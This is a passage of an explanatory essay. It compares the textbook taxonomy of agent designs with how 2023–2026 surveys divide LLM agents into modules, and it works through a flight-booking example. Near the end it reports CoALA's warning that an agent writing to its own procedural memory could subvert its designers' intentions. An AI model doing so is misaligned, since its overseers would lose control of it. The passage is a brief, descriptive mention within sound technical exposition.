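# How surveys of LLM-based agents revise the textbook agent taxonomy

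## The textbook's agent designs, and what an LLM agent is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a self-driving car. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) groups agents by how they choose actions: by reflex, by using a model of the world, by pursuing a goal, or by maximising utility, a measure of desirability. More than 1,400 schools have used the textbook, which first appeared in 1995 and is now in its fourth edition.

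Since 2023, researchers have published several surveys of a newer kind of system, the LLM agent, in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions in a loop with an environment. The surveys mostly describe an agent by listing its parts, typically a profile, a memory, a planning component and a set of actions. Most of their diagrams don't include utility.

### Agents, percepts and performance

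Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot perceives through cameras and acts through motors. A software agent receives file contents, network packets and typed or spoken input, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying information. They offer the concept as a tool for analysis and draw no sharp line between agents and non-agents. A pocket calculator fits the definition because it displays 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but describing it as an agent does not help anyone understand it better.

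A percept is what an agent's sensors detect at a given moment, and the percept sequence is the complete history of its percepts. The agent function describes the agent's behaviour mathematically by mapping each percept sequence to an action. The agent program implements this function on a physical machine.

In principle, a designer could write the agent function as a table with one row for every possible percept sequence. If there are |P| possible percepts and the agent receives T of them in its lifetime, the table needs |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ rows. For chess, the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Russell and Norvig see the work of AI as getting rational behaviour from a small program instead of a vast table.

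"Rational" here is defined relative to a performance measure, an external standard that scores the sequence of environment states an agent brings about. For each percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected score, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its designers built in. Rationality depends on the expected score rather than the actual one, so a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a door that has fallen off an airliner was still rational to cross.

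The measure scores the state of the environment and ignores the agent's own view of its success. The third edition's version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (2010), explains that this is because an agent that graded itself could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. Choosing a good measure is hard. If a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up, the rational policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each time step works better. Under that measure, in a world of two squares that stay clean once cleaned, a program that sucks up any dirt it finds and otherwise moves to the other square is rational. If the designer also deducts a point per move, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

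### Four ways to choose an action

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's chapter on the subject, start from a skeleton that all their agent programs share. In lightly adapted notation:

```
function SKELETON-AGENT(percept)
    memory ← UPDATE-MEMORY(memory, percept)    # store what came in
    action ← CHOOSE-BEST-ACTION(memory)        # decide
    memory ← UPDATE-MEMORY(memory, action)     # store what was done
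    return action
```

Each call gives the agent program a single percept, so an agent that needs its history has to keep it in memory, which persists between calls. Outside observers apply the performance measure, which is not part of the program. A program can often score well without stating the measure, as a routine for computing square roots does.

The designs differ in how they carry out the middle step. The textbook's running example is an automated taxi. It should reach the right destination quickly, cheaply, safely, legally and comfortably, and make a profit, though some of these aims conflict.

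A **simple reflex agent** chooses its action from the current percept alone, using condition–action rules. One rule for the taxi is to brake if the car in front is braking.

```
function SIMPLE-REFLEX-AGENT(percept)
    state  ← INTERPRET-INPUT(percept)     # "car in front is braking"
    rule   ← RULE-MATCH(state, rules)     # first rule that fits
    action ← rule.ACTION                  # "initiate braking"
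    return action
```

A reflex agent's rules are a conceptual description of how it connects percepts to actions, and a logic circuit or a neural network can implement the same connection. The design works only when the current percept contains everything relevant to the decision. On some older cars, for example, a single video frame does not show whether the red lights at the back are brake lights or ordinary taillights. A reflex taxi behind such a car would either brake continuously or never brake.

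A **model-based reflex agent** deals with this by keeping an internal state that reflects parts of the world it cannot currently observe. To detect braking, the program needs only the previous camera frame, which lets it recognize two red lights coming on together. To change lanes, the taxi has to keep track of cars that are out of view. Updating the state requires a transition model, which describes how the world changes by itself and in response to the agent's actions, and a sensor model, which describes how the world is reflected in percepts (droplet shapes in the image mean a wet lens). The pseudocode replaces INTERPRET-INPUT with a function that combines the old state, the last action, the new percept and the two models, but leaves the rule-matching unchanged. The resulting state is still a best guess, because the taxi cannot see around the truck ahead.

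An agent's internal state need not describe the outside world. The third edition's *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a taxi on its way home. The destination is part of the taxi's internal state, because the taxi could be in exactly the same place at the same time and be heading somewhere else.

A taxi at a crossroads can't choose a turn from knowledge of the roads and traffic alone, because the right turn depends on where the passenger wants to go. A **goal-based agent** therefore also has a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. It uses its model to predict where each turn leads and picks one that gets there. When this takes a long series of turns, the program needs search or planning, the subfields of AI that deal with finding sequences of actions. A goal-based taxi brakes because it predicts that nothing else will avoid a collision, whereas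 a reflex taxi brakes because a rule connects brake lights to braking. The goal-based design takes more computation but is far easier to change. A new destination requires replacing only the goal, while a reflex agent would need a new set of rules. In another example from the 1995 chapter, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work when it starts to rain, and all the behaviour that depends on the estimate changes with it.

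Many routes reach the destination, however, and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A goal only divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A **utility-based agent** has a utility function, which gives each state, or sequence of states, a number for how desirable it is. The function helps where goals are inadequate. It sets the trade-off between aims that conflict, such as speed and safety. It also helps when no aim is certain to succeed, because the agent can weigh each aim's chance of success against its importance by choosing the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). According to the 1995 chapter, goals are cruder but let an agent act as soon as it finds an action that satisfies them, and in some cases a designer can translate a utility function into a set of goals that produces identical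 decisions.

According to the fourth edition, the designs differ in "the kind of information made explicit and used in the decision process". The classification concerns the program, so two taxis could drive the same route in the same way and still belong to different designs.

| Name in 1995 | Name in the fourth edition | What the program uses explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex agents | Simple reflex agents | Current percept, condition–action rules |
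| Agents that keep track of the world | Model-based reflex agents | Internal state, a model of the world, condition–action rules |
| Goal-based agents | Goal-based agents | Internal state, a model, predicted results of actions, goals |
| Utility-based agents | Utility-based agents | Internal state, a model, predicted results of actions, a utility function |

The last row describes the standard diagram, but Russell and Norvig note an exception. A "model-free" agent can learn which action is best in a situation without learning how that action changes the environment, and they still class it as utility-based.

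Later editions also add the learning agent, but the fourth edition still lists four basic kinds of agent program and treats learning as something any of them can have. A learning agent has four parts. The performance element, which was previously the whole agent, takes in percepts and selects actions. A critic measures the results against a fixed performance standard, a learning element uses that feedback to modify the performance element, and a problem generator suggests exploratory actions that may look poor in the short run but yield new information.

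### Performance measure and utility function

The first exercise in the 1995 chapter is to explain the difference between a performance measure and a utility function. The two are easy to confuse because both assign scores and can express the same preferences.

The designer or the users apply a performance measure from outside to judge what the agent did, whereas a utility function is part of the agent program, which uses it to decide what to do next. Russell and Norvig call the utility function "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximises its utility is also rational by the outside standard if the two agree, but not if they disagree. Suppose the owners of a taxi firm care about safety and punctuality, but their taxis' utility function counts only journey time. The taxis will speed, and the better they are at maximising utility, the worse they may do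 by the owners' measure.

An agent can also do well by a performance measure without having a utility function. The two-square vacuum cleaner, for example, is a simple reflex agent, and it is rational. The textbook later proves that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function whose expected value it was trying to maximise. This result is about behaviour, and gives no reason to expect such a function in the agent's program. An explicit utility function is still useful in practice, because one general-purpose algorithm can then make rational decisions with whichever function the designer supplies.

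According to the historical notes in the textbook's fourth edition, early AI researchers mostly avoided utilities and worked with goals. Interest in probabilistic methods revived in the 1980s, and a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to bring about a rapid shift towards utility-based agents in the 1990s.

Earlier editions assumed that human designers supply the agent's objective. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig allow that the agent may be uncertain what the people it works for want, and has to learn it. The agent still contains a utility function, but treats it as open to revision. For example, a taxi does not know whether a new passenger prefers a fast ride or a gentle one. If it sounds its horn continuously to warn pedestrians, and people cover their ears, swear and perhaps cut the wires, it can use their reactions to correct its utility function.

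### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, according to the *LLM literacy series*, teaching material on a University of New Mexico website. To produce a reply, software repeatedly has the model predict a token and adds it to the text. Training on a very large body of text sets the network's numerical parameters, or weights, and stores many facts in them. *Parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. After this training, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on additional data, for instance so that it follows instructions.

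A prompt is the text the model receives. In most products, the developer writes one part, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and the user writes another. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. Its size varies between models from a few thousand tokens to more than a million. The system prompt, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and new message all take up space in it, and the reply has to fit in what remains. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so an earlier exchange can influence the next reply only if the surrounding software puts it, or a summary of it, back into the context.

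A model on its own produces only output such as text. Tools let that output have effects. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run, such as a web search, a calculator or a command that edits a file. The developer puts each tool's name, purpose and inputs in the context. The model can then produce a tool call instead of an ordinary answer. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the function and adds the result to the context.

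An LLM agent is what results when software repeats these steps until the task is finished:

```
function LLM-AGENT(task)
    context ← instructions + tool descriptions + task
    repeat
        output  ← MODEL(context)
        context ← context + output
        if output has no tool call then return output
        result  ← RUN-TOOL(output)
        context ← context + result
```

Suppose a user asks for the total of all unpaid invoices in a folder, and the agent has a file-search tool and a calculator. On the first pass, the model produces a call to the search tool with "unpaid" as the search term. The software runs the search and appends the three invoices it finds to the context. On the second pass, the model receives this longer context, which includes the amounts, and produces a call to the calculator. On the third pass, the context contains the sum, the model writes an ordinary sentence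 with the answer, and the loop ends. Working systems add much more, such as a limit on the number of passes or a rule that a person must approve certain calls.

The loop closely matches the 1995 skeleton. The context serves as the memory, and the call to the model replaces CHOOSE-BEST-ACTION. User messages and tool results are the percepts, and tool calls and replies are the actions. The agent program in the textbook's sense is therefore the model, prompt and loop together, so the same model with a different prompt or different tools makes a different agent.

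This program is harder to place among the four designs. The textbook distinguishes them by what information the program makes explicit, and here that is mainly the text in the context. The user's request serves as a goal, and earlier tool results serve as internal state. Much of the agent's knowledge of how the world responds to its actions is in the model's weights, along with any rules or preferences the model learned in training, and the loop's code does not distinguish among them.

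## How the surveys divide an LLM agent into parts

The textbook classifies agent programs by how they choose actions. Surveys of LLM agents mostly list the parts, or modules, that a designer has to add to a language model to make it an agent. These lists overlap but are not identical.

### The first lists, 2023 to 2024

Weng (2023) published an early list of an agent's parts in a blog post on 23 June. The language model serves as the agent's "brain", and planning, memory and tool use support it. Planning includes breaking a task into subgoals and reviewing past actions for mistakes. Tool use means calling outside software, often for information that the model's weights lack. In the textbook's terms, then, Weng's tools are partly sensors and partly actuators.

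The list that later authors took up comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*. It appeared in August 2023, two months after Weng's post, and has four modules. The profiling module gives the agent a role, such as coder or teacher. The memory module lets it recall past behaviour, the planning module lets it plan future actions, and the action module turns its decisions into specific outputs. Influence among the modules runs in one direction:

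```
profile                     →  memory, planning
profile, memory, planning   →  action
```

Wang and colleagues built this list from the modules that researchers had already attached to language models, and their single framework covers most of them. They treat how an agent acquires its capabilities as a separate matter, comparing the architecture to a neural network's structure and the capabilities to the network's learned parameters.

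A month later, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided the agent into a brain, perception and action. It defines an agent much as the textbook does, as something that perceives through sensors, makes decisions and acts through actuators, and each part corresponds to one piece of that definition. The brain is described in the most detail. It stores memories and knowledge, reasons and plans, so memory and planning, two of Wang and colleagues' four modules, are both functions of the brain here.

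Also in September 2023, Sumers, Yao and colleagues proposed the CoALA framework in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. It describes an agent by its memory, its action space (the set of actions open to it) and its decision-making procedure. The action space includes both external actions and internal ones, such as reading from memory. CoALA is the only one of the early lists that treats the decision-making procedure as a separate part.

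*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) covers the whole field and has only a short section on agents, which divides an agent into three components: memory, planning and execution. The planning component makes a plan from what is in memory, and the execution component carries it out with the language model or outside tools. The profile has no component of its own, because designers usually keep it in long-term memory.

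*Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* (January 2024) lists the parts of an agent as a tuple, V = (L, O, M, A, R). The letters stand for the language model, an objective, memory, action and "rethink" (reflecting on the previous action and the feedback it produced). The list is unusual in counting both the model and the objective as parts. Tools and the environment are outside the tuple.

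### How four modules became the standard list

*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (April 2024) describes Wang and colleagues' survey as the first to summarise LLM agents systematically. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) divides the subject into how people build agents, how agents collaborate and how they evolve. For the first topic, it uses the same four modules as Wang and colleagues, under the names profile definition, memory mechanism, planning capability and action execution.

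Luo and colleagues call the four modules "pillars", as does *Contemporary Agent Technology* (September 2025), which compares LLM agents with older multi-agent systems. *From Language to Action* (August 2025), a review, calls them a "widely adopted architecture". One change since 2023 is that the modules form a loop. In the August review, memory shapes planning, and actions modify the memory and update the profile, whereas in Wang and colleagues' summary of the modules, actions do not affect the other modules.

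Applied researchers also use the list as a template. *LLM Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2025) describes an agent that tunes an algorithm's settings, with a framework consisting of profile, memory, planning and action, plus tools. In their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues say that a profile typically contains basic information such as age and career, psychological information and social information. They also name four formats for memory: natural language, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), databases and structured lists. Both the August review and the tuning paper include the same three kinds of profile information and the same four memory formats.

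The profile describes the agent in the original survey but the user in the tuning paper, and a user's personality has no obvious relevance to an algorithm's settings. This suggests that the list has spread partly by copying, so its popularity is weak evidence that these four are the right parts.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, January 2026) builds on Luo and colleagues' version but rearranges it. Its core components are perception, memory, actions and tools, and profiling. This restores perception, which Wang and colleagues had no module for. Planning moves, together with reflection, to a separate layer called the "cognitive architecture". The core components and the cognitive architecture are two of the taxonomy's six dimensions, and the other four are learning, multi-agent systems, environments, and evaluation. The paper's abstract lists the six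 differently, as perception, brain, planning, action, tool use and collaboration.

More recent lists concentrate on the harness, the software that surrounds the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) defines an LLM agent as a model plus a harness, and splits the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and work products, and a layer for verification and governance. It also tabulates earlier surveys, including two from April 2026 that divide the harness into six components and seven layers respectively.

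van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, use the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Russell and Norvig have a similar-looking formula in their third edition, "agent = architecture + program". By architecture they mean a computing device with sensors and actuators, which supplies the program with percepts, runs it and passes its choices to the actuators. A harness does much the same for a language model. But a harness also keeps track of state and controls the loop, and the older textbook assigns that work to the program. The two formulas therefore split an agent at different points.

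The table below compares the lists with the parts of a textbook agent. The matches are approximate, and a dash means a list has no separate part for that job.

| List | Percepts | Internal state | Goals | Choosing an action | Acting | No close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng, June 2023 | Tool use | Memory | – | "Brain", planning | Tool use | – |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2023 | – | Memory | – | Planning | Action | Profile |
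| Xi and colleagues, September 2023 | Perception | Brain | – | Brain | Action | – |
| Sumers and colleagues (CoALA), September 2023 | Action space | Memory | Memory | Decision-making | Action space | – |
| *A Survey of Large Language Models*, 2023 | – | Memory | – | Planning | Execution | – |
| *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents*, January 2024 | – | Memory | Objective | Language model, rethink | Action | – |
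| Luo and colleagues, March 2025 | – | Memory | – | Planning | Action | Profile |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, January 2026 | Perception | Memory | – | Planning, reflection | Actions and tools | Profiling |
| Guo and colleagues, June 2026 | Observation interface | Context manager, state store | – | Model, control loop | Action interface | Verification and governance |

Memory and action appear most consistently across the surveys' lists of parts, while perception and the profile appear in only some. Only one list includes the agent's objective as a separate part. Guo and colleagues deliberately exclude the objective because, in their view, it shapes a particular run but is not a component of the agent. None of the lists includes a utility function.

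### Kinds of agent and parts of an agent

The textbook also describes agents in terms of their parts. According to Russell and Norvig, each kind of agent program "combines particular components in particular ways". A goal-based taxi and a utility-based taxi both keep an internal state and predict the results of their actions, but the first checks those predictions against a goal, while the second scores them. The surveys still list components, but most no longer classify agents by how they use those components to decide.

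Sumers and colleagues are a partial exception, because their comparison of five existing agents has a column for decision-making. One of these agents, SayCan, controls a kitchen robot and scores all 551 of its fixed skills, such as "find the apple", before choosing one. Another, ReAct, works in digital environments such as Wikipedia. It writes out some reasoning, proposes a single action and carries it out without scoring alternatives. A diagram with boxes for memory, planning and action would not show this difference.

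There are still good reasons to list an agent's parts. A language model helps produce the action in almost every LLM agent, so sorting agents by decision procedure might put nearly all of them in one class. Designers have more varied choices about other things, such as what the agent remembers, and the surveys classify agents by those choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, distinguish agents that keep all their memory in the prompt from agents that add a separate long-term store. A list of parts also gives someone building an agent a checklist.

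This argument assumes that LLM agents make decisions in much the same way, which was roughly true in 2023. Sumers and colleagues observed that most systems only proposed a single action, as did three of the five agents they compared. The other two were SayCan and Tree of Thoughts, a problem-solving method that proposes several lines of reasoning, evaluates them and selects among them. As more agents compare alternatives before acting, a list of parts leaves out more of what distinguishes them.

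*Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* uses the textbook's kinds of agent, counting learning agents as a fifth kind. It places all LLM agents in that kind on the grounds that they can improve with experience. This classification does not specify how an LLM agent makes decisions, since an agent of any of the four basic designs can learn.

Guo and colleagues propose reconciling the old and new accounts by treating classical definitions as specifying what an agent must do, and descriptions of the harness as specifying how a deployed system does it. This works for the textbook's definition of an agent as something that perceives and acts, but not for the four designs, which already describe how a program works internally.

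### From production rules to CoALA

CoALA includes a decision-making procedure because it builds on an older tradition, the production system. A production is a rule for changing one string of symbols into another. For example, the rule XYZ → XWZ allows W to replace Y whenever Y stands between X and Z. In 1943 the logician Emil Post proposed describing logical systems with rules of this kind. Sumers and colleagues trace a line of development from Post's proposal to language models.

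A set of productions determines only which strings one can reach from a given start. An algorithm also needs control flow, a way to decide which rule to apply when several fit. One of their examples divides a number by five. The number is a row of strokes, and the program applies the first rule in the list that fits:

```
1.  *|||||   →  |*           # remove five strokes, count one
2.  *        →  *   (halt)   # fewer than five strokes remain
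3.  (empty)  →  *            # no asterisk yet: put one in front
```

Suppose the input is eleven strokes. Only rule 3 fits, so the program puts an asterisk in front of them. Rule 1 then fits twice and leaves `||*|`, at which point rule 2 stops the program. The two strokes before the asterisk are the quotient, and the one after it is the remainder. Swapping rules 1 and 2 would change only the procedure for choosing among the rules, but the program would then stop as soon as it had written the asterisk and give the answer 0, remainder 11.

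The next step came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* used productions to model thought. Their conditions could refer to an agent's goals and the state of the world, and the results could be actions. They gave the example of a thermostat with four rules, in degrees Fahrenheit:

- Between 70 and 72 degrees, stop.
- Below 32, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
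- Below 70 with the furnace off, turn the furnace on.
- Above 72 with the furnace on, turn it off.

At 25 degrees with the furnace off, the second and third rules both fit, so the thermostat needs control flow too.

AI researchers later built cognitive architectures, which connect a production system to sensors, actuators and several kinds of memory. Sumers and colleagues take Soar as their main example. Soar stores its productions in long-term memory and keeps recent percepts, goals and intermediate results in working memory. On each cycle, it finds the productions whose conditions match the contents of working memory. Some of these productions propose and rank actions. Soar selects the best one, and other productions carry it out. If no action is available, or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. It can also learn, either by giving more weight to productions that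 have led to good outcomes or by writing new ones.

Cognitive architectures have been used in robotics, military simulation and tutoring, but they have become less popular in AI over the past few decades. They need many hand-written rules and work only where logical statements can describe the situation. Sumers and colleagues argue that language models can help with both problems because they work on any text and learn their "rules" from data.

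The argument rests on an analogy between language models and production systems, which rewrite strings according to rules. A language model that receives a prompt X and adds a continuation Y performs the production X → X Y. A prompt can have many continuations, so "I went to the" could continue with "market" or "beach". The model gives each continuation Yᵢ a probability, P(Yᵢ | X), and the software samples one, which makes the model a probabilistic production system. The probabilities act as a simple form of control flow because they favour some productions over others, and changing the prompt changes which ones they favour.

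Longer procedures are sequences of productions. When a model answers a question, criticises its answer and tries again, the text grows from Q to QA, then QAC, then QACA, where Q is the question, A an answer and C the criticism. If language models resemble production systems, the components that researchers built around production systems may also suit language models. CoALA adapts these components as its memory, action space and repeated decision cycle, and replaces the hand-written rules with reasoning by the language model.

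The analogy has limits. Sumers and colleagues point out that people can read the rules of a traditional production system, whereas a language model consists of billions of parameters that are hard to interpret, and its output is partly random. The analogy also fits any program that adds text to text, since all such programs have the form X → X Y, so it is little evidence that a design like Soar's will improve a language model. Agents that perform well because of such a design would be better evidence, and Sumers and colleagues cite evidence of this kind for individual parts of the design. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores the skills it has learned as code, and it did better with this store than without it.

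### Is a bare language model a reflex agent?

A footnote in the third edition of Russell and Norvig gives "productions" as another name for a reflex agent's condition–action rules. If a language model is also a production system, then a language model without surrounding software might seem to be a reflex agent.

Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless" because they keep no information from one call to the next. A bare model, like a simple reflex agent, therefore has only its current input to go on. Suppose a user tells a bare model "I'm flying from Leeds" and then "Find me a flight to Lisbon". If the software passes on only the second message, the model has no information about where the trip starts. The textbook's reflex taxi has the same problem with brake lights, because a single camera image cannot always show whether the car ahead is braking.

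A reflex agent can be a neural network, so it does not need written rules. It can also choose actions at random. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that cannot sense which of two squares it is on. When its square is clean, it can flip a coin to decide which way to move, and it is still a simple reflex agent.

Once the software puts the first message back into the prompt, the agent as a whole has an internal state, so it is no longer a simple reflex agent, although the model itself has not changed. The classification therefore depends on whether it covers only the model or the whole agent program.

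Even a single reply can go beyond a reflex, because each token depends on the text so far, including what the model has just written. For example, the model can write that one flight lands too late for the user's meeting and then recommend another. Each token might count as a reflex, but over the whole reply the model predicts a result and compares it with a goal, as a goal-based agent does.

Agents of very different designs can use rules in the form of productions, so their use does not determine an agent's type. Soar, for example, runs on productions, yet it keeps goals in working memory and ranks possible actions before choosing one. A bare model comes closest to a simple reflex agent when it receives only the latest input and its output goes straight to a tool without any written reasoning. Few of the agents in the surveys work that way.

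### Booking a flight in both vocabularies

Suppose a user asks an LLM agent to book a Friday flight from Leeds to Lisbon that lands before 6 p.m. The system prompt begins "You are a travel assistant", and a note from an earlier conversation records that the user prefers aisle seats. The agent calls a search tool, which returns three flights, and then calls a booking tool.

The table describes this run first with the four-module list and then with the textbook's terms. Wang and colleagues compare the text in the context window to short-term memory, so the request and the search results go under short-term memory.

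| In the booking | Four-module list | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a travel assistant" | Profile | Built-in part of the agent program |
| The user's request | Short-term memory | Percept, which supplies the goal |
| The note about aisle seats | Long-term memory | Internal state |
| The three flights | Short-term memory | Percept, then internal state |
| Knowledge that a booking charges the user's card | No module | Transition model |
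| "Search first, then book" | Planning | Result of search or planning |
| The call to the booking tool | Action | Action |
| How much a late arrival matters compared with the fare | No module | Utility function |
| Whether the user got to Lisbon on time at a fair price | No module | Performance measure, outside the agent |

The four-module description covers the materials the agent works with, but it does not determine which flight the agent books. Suppose the search tool lists the cheapest flight first:

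| Flight | Fare | Lands | Chance of landing after 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 | 7.20 p.m. | 100% |
| B, with one change | £95 | 4.30 p.m. | 10%, if the user misses the connection |
| C, direct | £140 | 2 p.m. | 1% |

A simple reflex agent might have the rule "if a list of flights arrives, book the first one". It books flight A, which lands too late.

A goal-based agent predicts the result of each booking and looks for one that gets the user to Lisbon before 6 p.m. Flights B and C both do so if nothing goes wrong. The goal doesn't distinguish between them, so the agent books B, the first one it finds.

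A utility-based agent needs a number for how bad a late arrival is. If being late is as bad for the user as losing £600, the expected utility of each flight, in pounds, is:

```
A:   −80 − 1.00 × 600  =  −680
B:   −95 − 0.10 × 600  =  −155
C:  −140 − 0.01 × 600  =  −146
```

The agent books flight C. If being late is only as bad as losing £300, B scores −125 and C scores −143, so the agent books B.

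All three agents could have the same profile, stored note, tools, and plan to search and then book, so the four-module diagram would be identical for all of them. In an LLM agent built on the basic loop, the designer usually writes none of these decision rules into the code. The model receives the list of flights and produces a booking call, and its choice depends on the wording of the prompt and its training.

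## Percepts and internal state become perception and memory

### Why a textbook agent keeps a state

A textbook agent keeps an internal state to track what its sensors cannot currently detect. As Russell and Norvig explain, two situations can produce the same percept but require different actions. When their automated taxi is not checking its mirror, an empty lane and an occupied one look the same, but changing lanes is safe only if the lane is empty.

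The agent updates this state with its transition model, which covers how the world changes on its own and how the agent's actions change it. An overtaking car, for example, will generally be closer behind the taxi than it was a moment ago, and after five minutes of driving north on a freeway, the taxi is usually about five miles north of where it was. The agent can therefore revise its state even when no new percept arrives. If the taxi last saw a car behind it two seconds ago, it can infer that the car may now be alongside.

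The 1995 chapter has two names for what the agent stores. The skeleton program updates a variable called "memory" with each percept and action. The program for an agent that keeps track of the world uses a variable called "state", defined as "a description of the current world state". Surveys of LLM agents have adopted the term "memory", mostly for stored records of what has happened.

### The memory module

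In Wang and colleagues' four-module list, the memory module stores what the agent perceives so that the agent can use it in later actions. They model it on human memory, in which sensory memory registers an input, short-term memory holds it briefly and long-term memory keeps it. In an LLM agent, the context window serves as short-term memory and a searchable external store serves as long-term memory. Wang and colleagues found hardly any agents with only long-term memory, and they suspect this is because each action depends so closely on the ones just before it.

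The storage format affects what an agent can do with its memories. Plain language is flexible, and people can read it. Embeddings are faster to search. A database lets the agent add, change and delete individual records with exact commands. Agents can also combine formats. GITM, which plays Minecraft, searches its memory by embedding and gets back plain language.

Wang and colleagues divide the module's work into writing, reading and reflection. Writing has to deal with duplicate memories and limited space. Once GITM has collected five action sequences that achieved the same subgoal, a language model condenses them into a single plan that replaces them. RET-LLM has a store of fixed size and overwrites its oldest entries when the store is full. These agents discard memories because they are redundant or because space has run out, whereas the textbook taxi revises its state because the world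 has changed.

Reflection means drawing more general conclusions from stored memories. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a town, a language model runs 25 characters that reflect in this way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example of a character's memory, "Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm", which is stored with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding. To reflect, a character generates three questions from its recent memories, retrieves the memories relevant to those questions and derives five insights. For example, a character that has noted Klaus Mueller writing a research paper, asking a librarian for help with it and discussing it with Ayesha Khan can conclude that he is dedicated to his research.

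Reflection is closer to the textbook's state update than writing or reading is, because the agent infers something it has not directly observed. But reflection generalises over past events, whereas the taxi estimates where the other car is now.

### Choosing which memories to retrieve

A long-term store soon contains more than the context window can hold, so the agent has to select. Wang and colleagues summarise the usual methods in one formula, given here in lightly adapted notation:

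```
m* = the memory m in M that maximises
     α · recency(q, m) + β · relevance(q, m) + γ · importance(m)
```

M is the set of all stored memories, q is the query (such as the current task), and α, β and γ are weights. Importance depends only on the memory, not on the query. According to Sumers and colleagues, Generative Agents scores recency with a fixed rule, relevance by comparing embeddings, and importance with the language model. It sets all three weights to 1. Many other agents set α and γ to 0, which leaves only relevance.

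Suppose the flight-booking agent is about to choose a flight and has two stored notes:

| Note | Recency | Relevance | Importance | Total with equal weights | Total with recency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked about museums in Lisbon this morning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| The user missed a connection last year and was upset | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

With equal weights, the agent retrieves the note about the missed connection, which might lead it to book the direct flight. If the designer doubles the weight on recency, the agent retrieves the note about museums instead and may well book the cheaper flight with a change. Agents often retrieve several of the highest-scoring memories at once, but the weights still determine which ones reach the model.

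The formula ranks memories, not actions, although it resembles a utility function in adding up weighted scores and selecting the maximum. A high score means a piece of text is worth putting in the context. The formula doesn't predict what will happen if the agent books one flight or the other, and it assigns no value to either outcome. The weights affect the booking only indirectly, through the text the model receives.

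The recency score also partly substitutes for a world model, because old memories are more likely to be out of date and a low score helps keep them out of the context. It is a crude substitute if every memory's score decays at the same rate, since a user's birthday stays correct but a recorded fare may be wrong within an hour.

### CoALA's four kinds of memory

Sumers and colleagues' CoALA framework has one short-term memory and three long-term ones. Soar, an older cognitive architecture, has the same four kinds of memory. The textbook equivalents in the last column are approximate.

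| Kind of memory | What it contains | In the flight-booking agent | Closest part of a textbook agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Current percepts, active goals, results of reasoning and retrieval | The request and the three flights | Internal state |
| Episodic | Experience from earlier decision cycles | A log of last month's booking | Stored percepts and actions |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent | "The user prefers aisle seats" | Internal state, built-in knowledge |
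| Procedural | The model's weights and the agent's code | The model, the loop and the code that runs the tools | Agent program |

CoALA's working memory is the closest match to internal state. It persists between calls to the language model, and the software builds each prompt from part of it. It also contains the agent's active goals, which the 1995 chapter's goal-based design keeps separate from the description of the current state. CoALA has no separate step for predicting how the contents of working memory change between percepts. A designer who wants one must build it from reasoning actions, in which the language model processes those contents.

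Semantic memory can also describe the present world. Sumers and colleagues mention robotics research that uses a vision–language model, which handles images as well as text, to build a map of the robot's surroundings. They also mention Reflexion, an agent that reflects on failed attempts and stores facts such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". An agent that kept such a map or list of facts current as the world changed would have an internal state in the textbook's full sense.

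Procedural memory is a broad category. It includes the model's weights, which contain facts as well as skills, and those facts include much of the agent's information about how the world changes. CoALA counts any writing to long-term memory as learning, and warns that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to the other two long-term memories because it can easily introduce bugs or allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

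### A record of the past or an estimate of the present

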